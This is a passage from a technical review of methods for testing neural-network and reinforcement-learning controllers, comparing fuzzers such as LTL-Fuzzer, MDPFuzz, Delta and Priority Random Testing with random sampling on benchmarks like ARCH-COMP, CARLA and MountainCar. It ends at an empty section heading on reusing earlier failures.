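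The fuzzing loop doesn't depend on code coverage. Odena and Goodfellow replaced code coverage with a measure based on the network's internal values. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with a loss function they had deliberately written badly so that it could cause numerical errors. The network reached 98% accuracy on held-out images, and no image in the dataset produced a numerical error. Their fuzzer added random noise to images and quickly found inputs that made the calculation return "not a number". The experiment used single images and a flaw that the researchers had made likely, so it is weak evidence about closed-loop failures, but it shows that input mutation can work on a trained network.

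Guo and colleagues trace a line of research to the same problem. A network's decision logic is implicit in its parameters, so researchers had to redefine coverage for it. However, Modbat and MoMuT, the two tools that Zheng and colleagues set out to rule out, never measure coverage of the code under test. The failure of code coverage is therefore a reason not to use AFL on a network, but not a reason to reject those two tools.

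### LTL-Fuzzer aims at places in the code

Zheng and colleagues raise a more specific objection to LTL-Fuzzer, a tool that steers a program towards breaking a rule about the order of events. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) built it on AFL for C and C++ programs (*Linear-time Temporal Logic guided Greybox Fuzzing*). The tester writes the rule in linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which can express that one event must follow another but, unlike STL, has no time limits or margins.

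Their main example is Pure-FTPd, a file server that must reply with a particular error code when a user exceeds a storage quota. A violation has the form

$$\mathbf{F}\big(a \wedge \mathbf{F}(o \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg n)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point from now on" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "always from now on". The quota becomes active ($a$), the user later exceeds it ($o$), and from then on the server never sends the error message ($n$).

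The tester first lists the places in the source code where each of these statements can become true. For the quota, one is line 6072 of `ftpd.c`. This preparation took one author 20 minutes. LTL-Fuzzer inserts code at each place to report an event. It also converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the event sequences that break the rule.

The fuzzer then works through the automaton step by step. It finds an input that activates the quota, saves the part of the input that achieved this, and mutates only what comes after it. Its next target is a line where the quota can be exceeded. It favours mutated inputs whose execution comes closer to that line in the program's control-flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can follow which. To decide which saved beginning to extend, it scores each one by

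$$f = \frac{l_s}{l_s + l_a} + \frac{1}{l_i},$$

where $l_s$ measures the progress made through the automaton, $l_a$ is the shortest distance left to an accepting state, and $l_i$ is the length of the saved input. Short inputs that are close to a violation score highest.

This worked well on network software. Meng and colleagues tested 14 rules with known violations, giving each tool 24 hours per attempt:

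| Tool | Violations found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| LTL-Fuzzer | 14 | 1.91 hours |
| The same rule checker, but aimed at one fixed place in the code | 12 | 6.57 hours |
| AFLGo, which aims at one place and has no rule checker | 5 | 17.08 hours |
| A learned model of the program, searched by a model checker | 2 | 24 hours |

The averages count every failure as 24 hours. LTL-Fuzzer also found 15 previously unknown bugs using 50 rules from protocol documents, including the missing reply in Pure-FTPd.

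Zheng and colleagues object that a learned driving system has no equivalent of line 6072. Networks for perception, prediction and planning all influence the car's speed, so no single place in the code determines it. The braking controller has the same problem on a smaller scale. The line that computes $p$ runs ten times a second whether the car brakes or not, so every test reaches it and the distance to the target is always zero.

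That removes the guidance, but the rule checker can still be used. LTL-Fuzzer can attach a condition to a place in the code and report an event only when the condition holds. A tester could attach "the distance is below 1 m" to the line that reads the distance sensor. Zheng and colleagues plan something similar, in which their tool would report events from the messages that parts of a robot's software send one another. They give no results for this.

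In the comparison above, adding the rule checker to AFLGo raised the violations found from 5 to 12, and adding guidance from the automaton raised them only to 14. The checker may therefore be worth having even without the automaton guidance, although the version that found 12 still used distances in the code. For a neural controller, STL robustness could replace those distances, because it falls as the car gets closer to the obstacle.

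Rules with no time limit are also hard to test, because no finite run can prove that the error message will never come. LTL-Fuzzer therefore records a compressed copy of the program's memory at the start of each loop and reports a violation if the same state returns without the message. A moving car's position and speed may never repeat exactly, so this check would rarely succeed in a driving simulator. A requirement with a fixed time window, such as the 20 seconds in the braking example, avoids the problem.

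### Feedback can absorb or amplify a mutation

Mutation-based testing works best when a small change to a test causes a moderate change in the result. In a closed loop, the controller responds to the change at every step, and the effect can shrink or grow. As a simple model, suppose two runs start slightly apart and the difference between them is multiplied by a constant $r$ at each step:

$$e_k = r^k e_0.$$

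Over 5 seconds, the braking controller acts 50 times. If $r = 0.95$, starting the car 10 cm further back changes its final position by only 0.8 cm, so the fuzzer wastes a simulator run on a test almost identical to its parent. If $r = 1.05$, the final position changes by 1.15 m. Mutating a near miss can then lead to a very different outcome, so using the near miss as a seed may be little better than drawing a test at random.

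Both effects also occur in conventional feedback controllers. Engineers design these controllers to absorb disturbances, but a badly tuned one amplifies them. A fuzzer can measure the effect and adjust. MDPFuzz does part of this by calculating a sensitivity for each starting state, and a tester could make larger changes where small ones have no effect.

Feedback also makes it harder to use tests that prescribe a sequence of inputs. A MoMuT test can prescribe locking a car, waiting and opening a door, because the tester controls all three steps. The braking controller's later inputs depend on its own actions, so once the run begins, the tester can control the movement of a lorry ahead but cannot set the next distance reading without breaking the loop. A sequence that looks possible in the automaton may therefore never occur in the simulator, in which case the test ends without a verdict.

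### Inapplicable or inefficient?

The difficulties affect different parts of a tool, and most leave something that a tester can use:

| Difficulty | What no longer works | What a tester can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No state machine of the network | Walking through or mutating the network's own logic | Derive tests from a model of the requirements or environment |
| One abstract input covers a range | MoMuT's promise to expose the mutant's fault | Draw concrete values at random, at the cost of more runs |
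| The same code runs on every input | Guidance from statement or branch coverage | Guide the fuzzer with another signal |
| No place in the code marks a decision | Guidance towards a target line | Check rules on sensor readings or messages |
| Feedback changes the effect of a mutation | Prescribing every sensor reading | Mutate the initial state or external signals |

AFL and LTL-Fuzzer lose the guidance that makes them better than blind mutation, so it is reasonable to call them inapplicable to the network itself. Modbat can still run if it has a model of the requirements and a way to choose distances and speeds. MoMuT can also still run, but there is much less reason to use an hour of solver time on its tests.

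The evidence suggests that methods that mutate the inputs directly are inefficient for neural networks. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran the falsification tool S-TaLiRo on a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, each in a conventional version and a version with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. S-TaLiRo could test both versions given the requirement, the input ranges, the simulation time and the number of control points. It searched by simulated annealing, which repeatedly makes random changes to a test and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local minimum.

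The tool found violations in an average of 26.25 of 30 searches on the conventional versions and 18.25 on the neural ones. According to the text, it found violations of seven of the eight requirements on the conventional versions and five on the neural ones, but a table gives eight and six. A lower count doesn't necessarily mean the search performed worse, since a neural controller may have met a requirement that the conventional one broke.

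The steam condenser gives a cleaner comparison, because S-TaLiRo could find faults in all its controllers. It succeeded in all 30 searches on the conventional version, taking 0.2 seconds on average. On four neural versions, each trained with a different algorithm, it succeeded in 24 to 29 searches and took between 59.4 and 85.6 seconds. Yusuf and Gaaloul attribute the difference to the complexity of the neural versions. Slower simulation could explain part of it, since they measured seconds rather than counting runs, and the neural model has 215 blocks while the conventional one has 61. Even so, random input changes exposed a fault in most searches on every neural version, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such methods do not apply.

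## Setting the baseline: what counts as a failure and how often random tests find one

How well random testing works on a neural network controller depends partly on what the tester counts as a failure. If the oracle checks only whether a car hit an obstacle, it will report some collisions that no controller could have prevented.

### Starts that no controller could pass

Suppose the car in the braking example is travelling at 20 m/s and can slow down by at most 6 m/s². Its shortest stopping distance is

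$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 33.3\ \text{m}.$$

At 20 m/s, a car that starts 30 m from the obstacle hits it whatever the network does, so the collision doesn't show a fault in the network. The car must also stay 1 m from the obstacle, so no controller can pass a test that starts closer than 34.3 m. If a tester draws starting distances uniformly from 20 to 100 m, about 18% of tests would fail even with a perfect controller.

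For one car on a straight road, the formula is enough to exclude these starts. A driving test in CARLA can consist of 66 numbers, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) considered it impractical to check every combination, so they ran a second, independently trained controller from the same start and counted a failure only if that controller completed the task. This cautious rule discards a real fault if both controllers crash from a start that a third could have handled.

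He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, built a tool called Delta that trains its own second controller. Delta first runs an existing fuzzer, CureFuzz, for two hours and records everything the tested agent does. It then trains a "challenger" on these recordings by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without any further simulation. Finally, it runs both agents from the same initial state and reports a problem if

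$$R(\tau_{\text{challenger}}) > R(\tau_{\text{agent}}) + \delta,$$

where $R$ is the total reward for a run and $\delta$ is a margin that He and colleagues set to zero.

In the braking example, suppose the reward depends only on whether the car crashes. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, both agents crash and earn the same reward, so Delta reports no problem. At the same speed but 40 m away, it reports a problem if the tested agent crashes and the challenger stops in time.

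Delta also uses the difference in reward to choose seeds. Its "regret" score, $\exp(R_{\text{challenger}} - R_{\text{agent}})$, equals 1 when the agents do equally well and rises quickly when the challenger does better. Regret steers the search away from hopeless starts, which a fuzzer that favours low rewards can keep returning to because they produce the lowest rewards. When He and colleagues removed regret, the number of problems found in two hours fell from 5,450 to 2,238 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing up.

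These problems aren't necessarily safety failures. In MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the top. With a margin of zero, Delta reports a problem if the agent arrives just one step later than the challenger. Delta can also report a problem when the start makes a crash unavoidable, if the challenger crashes in a way that earns slightly more reward. A tester interested only in safety would have to also require that the challenger passes and the agent fails.

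Delta can also miss faults, because the challenger learns from the tested agent's runs and may have the same weaknesses. He and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a lower bound.

Their later retraining gives some idea of how many recorded failures came from hopeless starts. They retrained each agent on the runs in which the challenger had done better, then replayed the starts that had originally caused safety failures. The retrained two-legged robot, Walker2D, failed from an average of 5.6 of these starts, down from 251.8, so nearly all of its original failures were avoidable. On a one-legged robot, Hopper, 40.0 of 154.4 failures remained, which could be due to either hopeless starts or faults that the retraining didn't fix.

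If the simulator includes randomness, one run per agent is not enough. For a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, He and colleagues ran each agent five times from every start and reported a problem only if a statistical test showed that the challenger's rewards were higher. Delta found 87.8 problems on average, while the best of three other fuzzers, judged against the same challenger, found 32.4.

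### Counting the same fault more than once

A faulty region usually contains many starts, and a fuzzer that finds one failure can produce hundreds more by making small changes to it. He and colleagues counted Delta's findings in three ways:

| Environment | Problems reported | Grid cells containing a problem | Behaviour patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 105.6 | 81.0 | 3.8 to 100.2 |
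| MountainCar | 3,752.0 | 58.2 | 3.0 to 4.2 |
| Walker2D | 1,543.2 | 1,508.2 | 445.2 to 1,505.6 |

For the grid, they divided the range of each number in the initial state into five intervals (100 for MountainCar) and counted the cells that contained at least one problem. For the behaviour patterns, they measured how similar two runs were, allowing for differences in speed, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups of runs. The result depends on when the merging stops, so the table gives the range over three thresholds.

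On MountainCar, the 3,752 problems fall into three or four patterns of behavior, whichever threshold the tester picks. On CartPole, the number of patterns ranges from about 4 to about 100, depending largely on the threshold. The grid groups few of the Walker2D problems, because dividing each of the many joint angles and speeds into five intervals produces so many cells that almost every problem gets its own.

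None of these methods counts causes directly. Kang and colleagues give the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly. They therefore count two crashes as different if the start or the path differs. Almost every crash is different by that definition when starting positions vary continuously. In their experiments, random testing produced 5,731 "unique" crashes on MountainCar, although the tests varied only the car's starting position.

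### Checking that a reported failure is real

A reported failure can also come from an error in the testing tool. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares tools for testing and verifying systems that combine continuous and discrete behaviour. In its falsification category, participants run their tools on their own computers and submit the inputs that broke each requirement. The organisers then check that each input stays within the permitted range, that it really breaks the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026).

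The checks have found no sign of cheating, but they do catch mistakes. One fuel-control requirement applies only when the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees. Two tools found inputs just under that limit, but the file format rounded them to exactly 61.2, which made them invalid. Another tool, FalCAuN, samples signals only at intervals and can miss what happens in between. If a car must stop at some point, a tool that samples its speed every two seconds could miss a brief stop and wrongly report a violation.

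The organisers' validation software doesn't cover every benchmark yet, and some participants had technical problems with it. A missing confirmation therefore doesn't prove that the result was wrong.

### How many random tests a rare failure takes

The braking fault that affected one test in a thousand would take about 3,000 random tests to find with 95% probability. For any failure rate $p$, setting $(1 - p)^n$, the chance that all $n$ tests pass, to 5% gives

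$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

At a failure rate of 0.5%, the tester needs about 600 tests. That takes five hours if each run takes 30 seconds, which is practical.

The formula also bounds the failure rate when no test fails. After $n$ tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. At that confidence, 1,500 tests without a failure rule out rates above about 0.2%, but not a rate of 0.1%.

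The failure rate depends on the range of tests as well as on the controller. If the tester doubles the range of distances by adding only distances at which the car always stops, $p$ halves even though the network hasn't changed. Two published failure rates are comparable only if the testers drew their tests in the same way.

In the earlier example with ten numbers, each had to fall in a particular tenth of its range. Even if that widens to 30%, the probability of a failure is only

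$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006,$$

or about 6 in a million. Random testing would need 170,000 tests on average to find such a failure, which is 59 days at 30 seconds per run. A budget of 1,500 tests would have less than a 1% chance of success.

### An early comparison with 100 random signals

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2022), Song, Lyu and colleagues made one of the first systematic comparisons of conventional and learned controllers. They collected nine industrial models, including cruise control, automatic parking, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, and trained replacement controllers by reinforcement learning. They then drew 100 random input signals for each system and simulated both types of controller.

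Random testing found violations of the requirements classed as hard safety in both conventional and learned controllers, and neither type was consistently better. The conventional controllers of the steam condenser and a water tank broke their requirements, while the learned ones did not. For automatic parking and the wind turbine, the learned controllers did worse.

Every system also had at least one controller that never broke its hard safety requirement. Song and colleagues concluded that random sampling could not evaluate hard safety effectively. However, 100 tests are too few to support much of a conclusion, because a controller that fails 1% of random tests has a 37% chance of passing all 100.

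They next ran two falsification tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, on systems that had passed every random test, and concluded that existing tools were not effective enough on learned controllers. This selection excluded systems whose failures were common enough for random testing to find. It was reasonable for comparing the tools with one another, but the results can't show how often random testing succeeds on learned controllers in general.

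### Random sampling in ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP gives random sampling a larger budget. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run, and the results include uniform random sampling for comparison. Most problems have two versions. In the first, participants choose how to describe the input signal, as long as it is piecewise continuous and stays within the permitted range. The second prescribes the format, usually a piecewise constant signal with a fixed number of equal segments.

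Two of the benchmarks have neural network controllers. The network in NN keeps a magnet hovering at a position that the tester can change during the run. The network in SC regulates the pressure in a steam condenser and is recurrent, meaning that it carries information from one step to the next. The conventional systems include an automatic transmission (AT), five cars following one another (CC), an engine's fuel control (AFC) and a pacemaker (PM).

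The main requirement for the magnet is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,37]}\Big(|Pos - Ref| > \alpha + \beta|Ref| \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\,\big(|Pos - Ref| < \alpha + \beta|Ref|\big)\Big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.03$. $Pos$ is the magnet's actual position and $Ref$ the requested one. Whenever the magnet is further from the requested position than the tolerance allows, it has to return within 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. NNβ is the same requirement with $\beta$ raised to 0.04. NNx restricts the requested position to between 1.95 and 2.05. It requires the magnet to rise above 3.2 in the first second, then settle near 2 and stay there until the third.

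The table shows how often random sampling broke a selection of requirements, with the average number of simulations in brackets. The figures come from Khandait and colleagues.

| Case | Requirement | Participant's choice of signal | Prescribed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN (neural) | The magnet returns to its position in time | 10 of 10 (38.6) | 10 of 10 (277.2) |
| NNβ (neural) | The same, with a wider tolerance | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 (357.8) |
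| NNx (neural) | The magnet rises, then settles | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (457.1) |
| SC (neural) | Pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 for 5 s | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AT1 | Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| AT2 | Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 of 10 (7.6) | 10 of 10 (18.8) |
| AT51 | The car stays in first gear for 2.5 s after entering it | 1 of 10 (923.0) | 10 of 10 (20.5) |
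| CC4 | The gap between the last two cars repeatedly reaches 8 and stays there for a while | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CCx | All gaps stay above 7.5 | 7 of 10 (338.1) | 6 of 10 (396.7) |
| AFC27 | The fuel mixture recovers after a sudden change in throttle | Not used | 0 of 10 |
| AFC29 | The fuel mixture stays close to its target | Not used | 10 of 10 (25.1) |
| PM | The pacemaker delivers between 8 and 15 beats in 10 s | 8 of 10 (571.8) | 6 of 10 (575.8) |

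For the first version, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list the 2025 competition results. The figures for random sampling are the same wherever the two tables overlap, so the 2026 figures are not an independent repeat. The 2025 list also includes a conventional collision-avoidance system for an F-16 aircraft, in which random sampling never found a failure.

In these 2025 results, random sampling found a violation in all ten runs for 11 of the 17 conventional requirements, but for only one of the four neural ones. This is limited evidence that random testing works poorly on neural controllers, because the four neural requirements involve only two networks and three of them concern the same magnet.

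In the magnet results, how often random sampling finds a failure depends heavily on the requirement. When the requested position is 2, raising $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.04 widens the tolerance from 0.065 to 0.085. With the same network and plant, random sampling finds a failure in all ten runs at $\beta = 0.03$ but in none at $\beta = 0.04$ (NNβ). At 0.03 it needs 38.6 simulations on average, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.6%, although with only ten runs the plausible range is roughly 1.2% to 4.4%. At 0.04 the ten runs used 15,000 simulations without finding a failure, so the rate is probably below 0.02%.

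The shape of the signal also matters. With the prescribed format, which divides the magnet's reference signal into three constant segments, NN became harder to break and the other two magnet requirements became easier. This may be because sudden jumps in the requested position cause large but brief errors, while a signal that keeps changing causes small errors that last. The results varied even more for AT51, a conventional case, which random sampling broke in only one run with the first format and in all ten with the second.

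The averages in the table can mislead, because they leave out runs that found nothing. For NNβ with the prescribed signal, the four successful runs took 357.8 simulations on average, which suggests a failure rate of 0.28%. The other six runs used 9,000 simulations without finding a failure. Including them gives

$$\frac{4}{4 \times 357.8 + 6 \times 1{,}500} \approx 0.04\%,$$

about a seventh of the first estimate.

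AT1 shows that a conventional system can be just as hard for random sampling. Even full throttle throughout the run takes the car only slightly over the speed limit, so a violation probably needs several throttle values near their maximum and the brake values near zero. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that a large language model given the names of the inputs broke AT1 on its first simulation in all ten runs. FReaK, a tool that searches a learned substitute model, broke each of the three neural requirements that random sampling never broke in 2025, and it did so in every run.

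Guided search sometimes did worse than random sampling. On the first version of NN, three tools that used feedback from earlier tests also succeeded in all ten runs, but they needed between 72.9 and 366.9 simulations on average, compared with 38.6 for random sampling. One of them, ForeSee, also found a failure of NNβ in nine runs, while random sampling never did. With the prescribed signal, every other tool with results for NN needed fewer simulations than random sampling. On this network, guidance seems to have helped mainly when failures were rare.

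### Random testing against five fuzzers

The comparison by Kang and colleagues, published in July 2026, tests reinforcement-learning agents instead of the ARCH-COMP models. It includes random testing and five fuzzers:

- MDPFuzz, in an updated version that follows the simplifications of a replication study.
- CureFuzz, which favours tests leading to unfamiliar states.
- G-Model, which uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce unusual tests.
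- SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles previous runs.
- QDFuzz, which searches for failures and for different kinds of behaviour at the same time.

The agents controlled a car in MountainCar, a two-legged robot on rough ground in BipedalWalker, and a car in CARLA. They failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of 1,000 random tests, respectively. The researchers chose agents with low failure rates because almost any method can find failures in a poor agent. Tests changed one number in MountainCar, 15 in BipedalWalker and 63 in CARLA.

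A MountainCar run failed if the car didn't reach the top within 200 steps, and a BipedalWalker run failed if the robot fell within 300 steps. A CARLA run failed if the car collided or didn't reach its destination within 200 steps. The second controllers, used to check whether a start was hopeless, failed 0% of random tests in MountainCar and BipedalWalker and 2.5% in CARLA, so the check is least reliable in CARLA. Each method had 12 hours per environment on the same hardware, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. The table gives the average number of crashes, with the share of tests that crashed in brackets.

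| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |

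Random testing came second in the first two environments and fourth in CARLA. Across all three, Kang and colleagues found that MDPFuzz was significantly better than every other method, while random testing and QDFuzz shared second place. Random testing found more crashes than CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz in every environment. These results count against a general claim that random tests do not apply to neural controllers.

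Much of random testing's success came from speed. It ran 444,764 tests on BipedalWalker in 12 hours, or about ten per second, because it spent no time analysing results. QDFuzz ran only 131,919, but its tests crashed three times as often. At these rates, QDFuzz would have found far more crashes than random testing in the same number of tests, and more than MDPFuzz. When the simulator is slow, the number of tests a method needs matters more than the time it spends choosing them.

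CARLA is closer to that situation. Each test took about 18 seconds, and all six methods completed between 1,909 and 2,380 tests. Four of the five fuzzers found at least 140 crashes, but some results varied widely between runs. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes with a standard deviation of about 160, and QDFuzz averaged 195 with a standard deviation of about 133. Random testing averaged 157, with a standard deviation of only about 7. QDFuzz's lead over random testing could easily be chance. G-Model's smaller lead is more convincing because its standard deviation was only about 18.

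CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds on BipedalWalker and found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five runs, which suggests that it stops using a seed once that seed has led to a crash. Kang and colleagues note that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively and ran out of them before the 12 hours were over. The two fuzzers' low crash counts therefore partly reflect the size of the initial pool, and might have been higher with more seeds.

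The number of crashes is also a poor measure of their variety. When grouped by the paths the agents took, MDPFuzz's crashes in CARLA formed 2 groups on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model. On BipedalWalker, random testing produced 15.8 groups, close to QDFuzz's 16.4 and more than MDPFuzz's 13.0. A tester who wants different kinds of failure might therefore prefer random testing to MDPFuzz, even though random testing found fewer crashes.

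When the crashes were grouped by their starting conditions, random testing produced only 2 groups in each environment, while CureFuzz produced 12 in CARLA and SeqDivFuzz produced 8 on BipedalWalker. The crashes each method found also came from almost entirely different initial seeds, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining the methods.

Finally, the researchers retrained the agent on the BipedalWalker crashes. After training on random testing's crashes, the agent failed 2.6% of the 1,000 original tests, up from 1.6%. Training on QDFuzz's crashes reduced the number QDFuzz found afterwards by 41.5%, but increased the number MDPFuzz found by 30.7%. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes, yet an agent trained on them had fewer failures under all six methods.

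Crashes found by random testing were more useful for training a warning system. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the last 25 steps before a crash. When trained on crashes from random testing, it classified runs from the five fuzzers with 93% to 100% accuracy.

### Making a comparison fair

These experiments suggest several rules for comparing a new method with random testing. The first is that a study should report both the number of simulations and the time used. ARCH-COMP measures the budget in simulations, partly because participants use different computers, while Kang and colleagues fixed the time and the hardware. This choice can change the ranking, as the BipedalWalker results show.

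Tools with the same simulation budget can also differ in how much manual preparation went into them. The ARCH-COMP entry ATheNA steers its search with scoring functions that its developers wrote by hand for each requirement after studying the model. One function for AT51, for example, pushes the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50%. The budget of 1,500 simulations does not account for that work. One Ψ-TaLiRo entry was instead at a disadvantage because it spread 1,500 simulations over all the requirements for a model. Its ten transmission requirements therefore shared the number of simulations that other tools could use for each one.

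The random baseline has to draw inputs from the same range and use the same signal format and oracle as the method it is compared with. On AT51, counting unsuccessful runs, random sampling found a failure about once in 14,400 simulations with one signal format and once in 20 with the other. A new method no better than random sampling would therefore look hundreds of times better if it were tested with the easier format and the baseline with the harder one.

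Chance affects all these methods, so repeated runs are necessary, and ten runs can confirm only large differences. Suppose one tool breaks a requirement in all ten runs and another in seven. If the tools were equally good and three of the twenty runs found no violation, those three would still all belong to the same tool about 21% of the time. Ten successes against none, as with random sampling on NN and NNβ, would almost never happen by chance.

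## Choosing the starting tests

A random baseline needs only a range to sample from. A fuzzer also needs seeds, and if it makes small changes to them, its tests may never leave the part of the range where the seeds lie.

### What makes a good seed

A seed should be a state that the system could reach in use. Suppose the sensor in the braking example detects obstacles from 100 m away. A test that starts at 40 m and 20 m/s skips the 60 m over which the network would normally slow the car. It can represent an obstacle that appears suddenly, such as a van pulling out of a side road, but it is weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary approaches.

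If the controller is a recurrent network, such as the one that controls the steam condenser, a test that starts in the middle of a run also needs a plausible memory of earlier steps. A short warm-up before the test can produce that memory, so the tester doesn't have to invent it. *TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which generates driving scenarios from traffic rules, places the car one stretch of road before the point where the test begins, so that it has time to settle at a steady speed.

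The numbers in a seed also have to be physically possible together. If a tester draws each joint angle of a two-legged robot separately, one leg may start inside the other. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) avoids this on a simulated humanoid by starting from a standing pose and changing each of 47 positions and velocities by at most 0.01. It also requires that some sequence of actions could pass the test, since failure can be unavoidable even from a physically possible start.

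A seed is most useful if a small change to it alters the controller's behaviour. A tester who has one passing and one failing test can find such a seed by repeatedly halving the distance between them. For example, the invented network brakes too late at 70 to 72 m and 20.0 to 20.3 m/s. At 20.1 m/s, it passes from 80 m and fails from 71 m. Further runs at that speed pass from 75.5 m, 73.25 m and about 72.1 m and fail from about 71.6 m, so these four simulations locate the edge of the fault to within 0.6 m.

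Without a known failure, starting from passing tests with low robustness works only if the margin shrinks gradually towards the fault. In this example the change is sudden. The car stops comfortably in tests just outside the faulty region, but just inside it the network waits 3 seconds and the car crashes. A start at 35 m and 20 m/s, barely beyond the shortest possible stopping distance, has a much smaller margin than the tests just outside the region but is far from the fault.

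### The hidden cost of random seeds

Uniform sampling is the usual way to fill a seed pool. It requires no knowledge of the task and samples the whole range evenly. The seeds still add to the testing time, because the fuzzer has to run them before it can compare mutated tests with their parents.

Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random passing tests each as seeds and counted how many further tests they needed to find a first failure. In MountainCar, where the agent failed 56 of 100,000 random tests, MDPFuzz needed 96 further tests on average, compared with 2,177 for random testing. Including the 2,000 seeds, MDPFuzz's total is 2,096, almost the same as for random testing. At that failure rate, running 2,000 random tests to collect seeds also has a 67% chance of finding at least one failure, which would make the search unnecessary. For their CartPole agent, which failed 226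 of 100,000 tests, the chance is 99%.

Analysing the seeds can take even longer than running them. On the humanoid, MDPFuzz took about 553 seconds to analyse a single test, mostly because of its check for unfamiliar states. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched that check off.

### Starting where the task is hard

In the title of Lin and colleagues' paper, "failure-based" refers to prior knowledge of where failures are likely, not to reusing old failures. A person who understands the task can often guess which starts are difficult. A pole is harder to balance if it is already tilted and moving, a taxi's task is harder if the passenger is far away, and a driving agent's task is harder on a busy road. The tester writes down the hardest value for each number in the test, and Priority Random Testing (PRT) tries values near those first while spreading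 the rest evenly.

PRT builds its tests one number at a time. Suppose existing tests of the braking controller start at 60, 64, 72 and 88 m, and the permitted range is 60 to 100 m. PRT chooses 100 m first because it is the farthest from any existing test, 12 m from the one at 88 m. It chooses 80 m next, which is in the middle of the widest gap between two tests but only 8 m from each of them. This rule favours the ends of the range, where the hardest starts often are.

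With several numbers per test, PRT first fills in the number with the widest gap relative to its range. It then keeps only the existing tests that are close to the new value and repeats the procedure on the remaining numbers. If there are $n$ existing tests of $M$ numbers each, it keeps a share of about

$$\tau = (n+1)^{-1/M}$$

at each step. For 99 tests of two numbers, that is a tenth. Some randomness remains in where a value falls within its gap, and a setting called confidence controls how much.

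In MountainCar the hardest start should be in the middle of the range, at the bottom of the valley with no speed. The tester therefore swaps the middle and the ends. For a number $t$ between 0 and 1, the swap is

$$F(t) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - t, & t \le 0.5 \\ 1.5 - t, & t > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

PRT does not use the results of earlier tests, so a tester could use its output directly as seeds for a fuzzer. Lin and colleagues instead used PRT as a complete testing method. They trained four agents until each failed fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests, then measured the average number of tests before the first failure over 20 repetitions. QD in the table is a search for varied behaviour, related to QDFuzz in the earlier comparison.

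| Method | CartPole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 62.7 | 70.2 | 444.3 | 524.9 |
| Random | 491.5 | 532.8 | 2,177.1 | 1,261.3 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341.4 | 616.1 | 96.0 | 1,268.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,182.6 | 613.5 | 1,502.4 | 1,116.6 |
| QD | 1,616.5 | 566.9 | 656.1 | 1,789.3 |
| G-Model | 657.5 | 836.3 | over 96,192 | 4,008.2 |

PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing to find a failure. The humanoid result is the weakest. Random testing took 1,261 tests there, partly through bad luck. With 112 failures in 100,000 tests, it should need about 893 on average, which would reduce PRT's saving to 41%. PRT's lead over CureFuzz and QD on the humanoid was also not statistically significant.

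The guess about difficulty can be inexact. In MountainCar, Lin and colleagues expected failures around a position of −0.5, but the failures were near −0.3. PRT still needed about a fifth as many tests as random sampling.

However, they also changed the usual starting ranges in three of the environments, and in two of those the hardest starts then lay at the edges, where PRT looks first. They did use three separately trained agents to check that the failures were avoidable. On a range whose edges are easy or whose difficult region is unknown, PRT would lose the advantage of looking at the edges first and offer only its even spread. The braking fault at 70 to 72 m is an example of an unknown region, because nothing about the task would lead a tester to suspect that distance.

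### Reusing earlier failures

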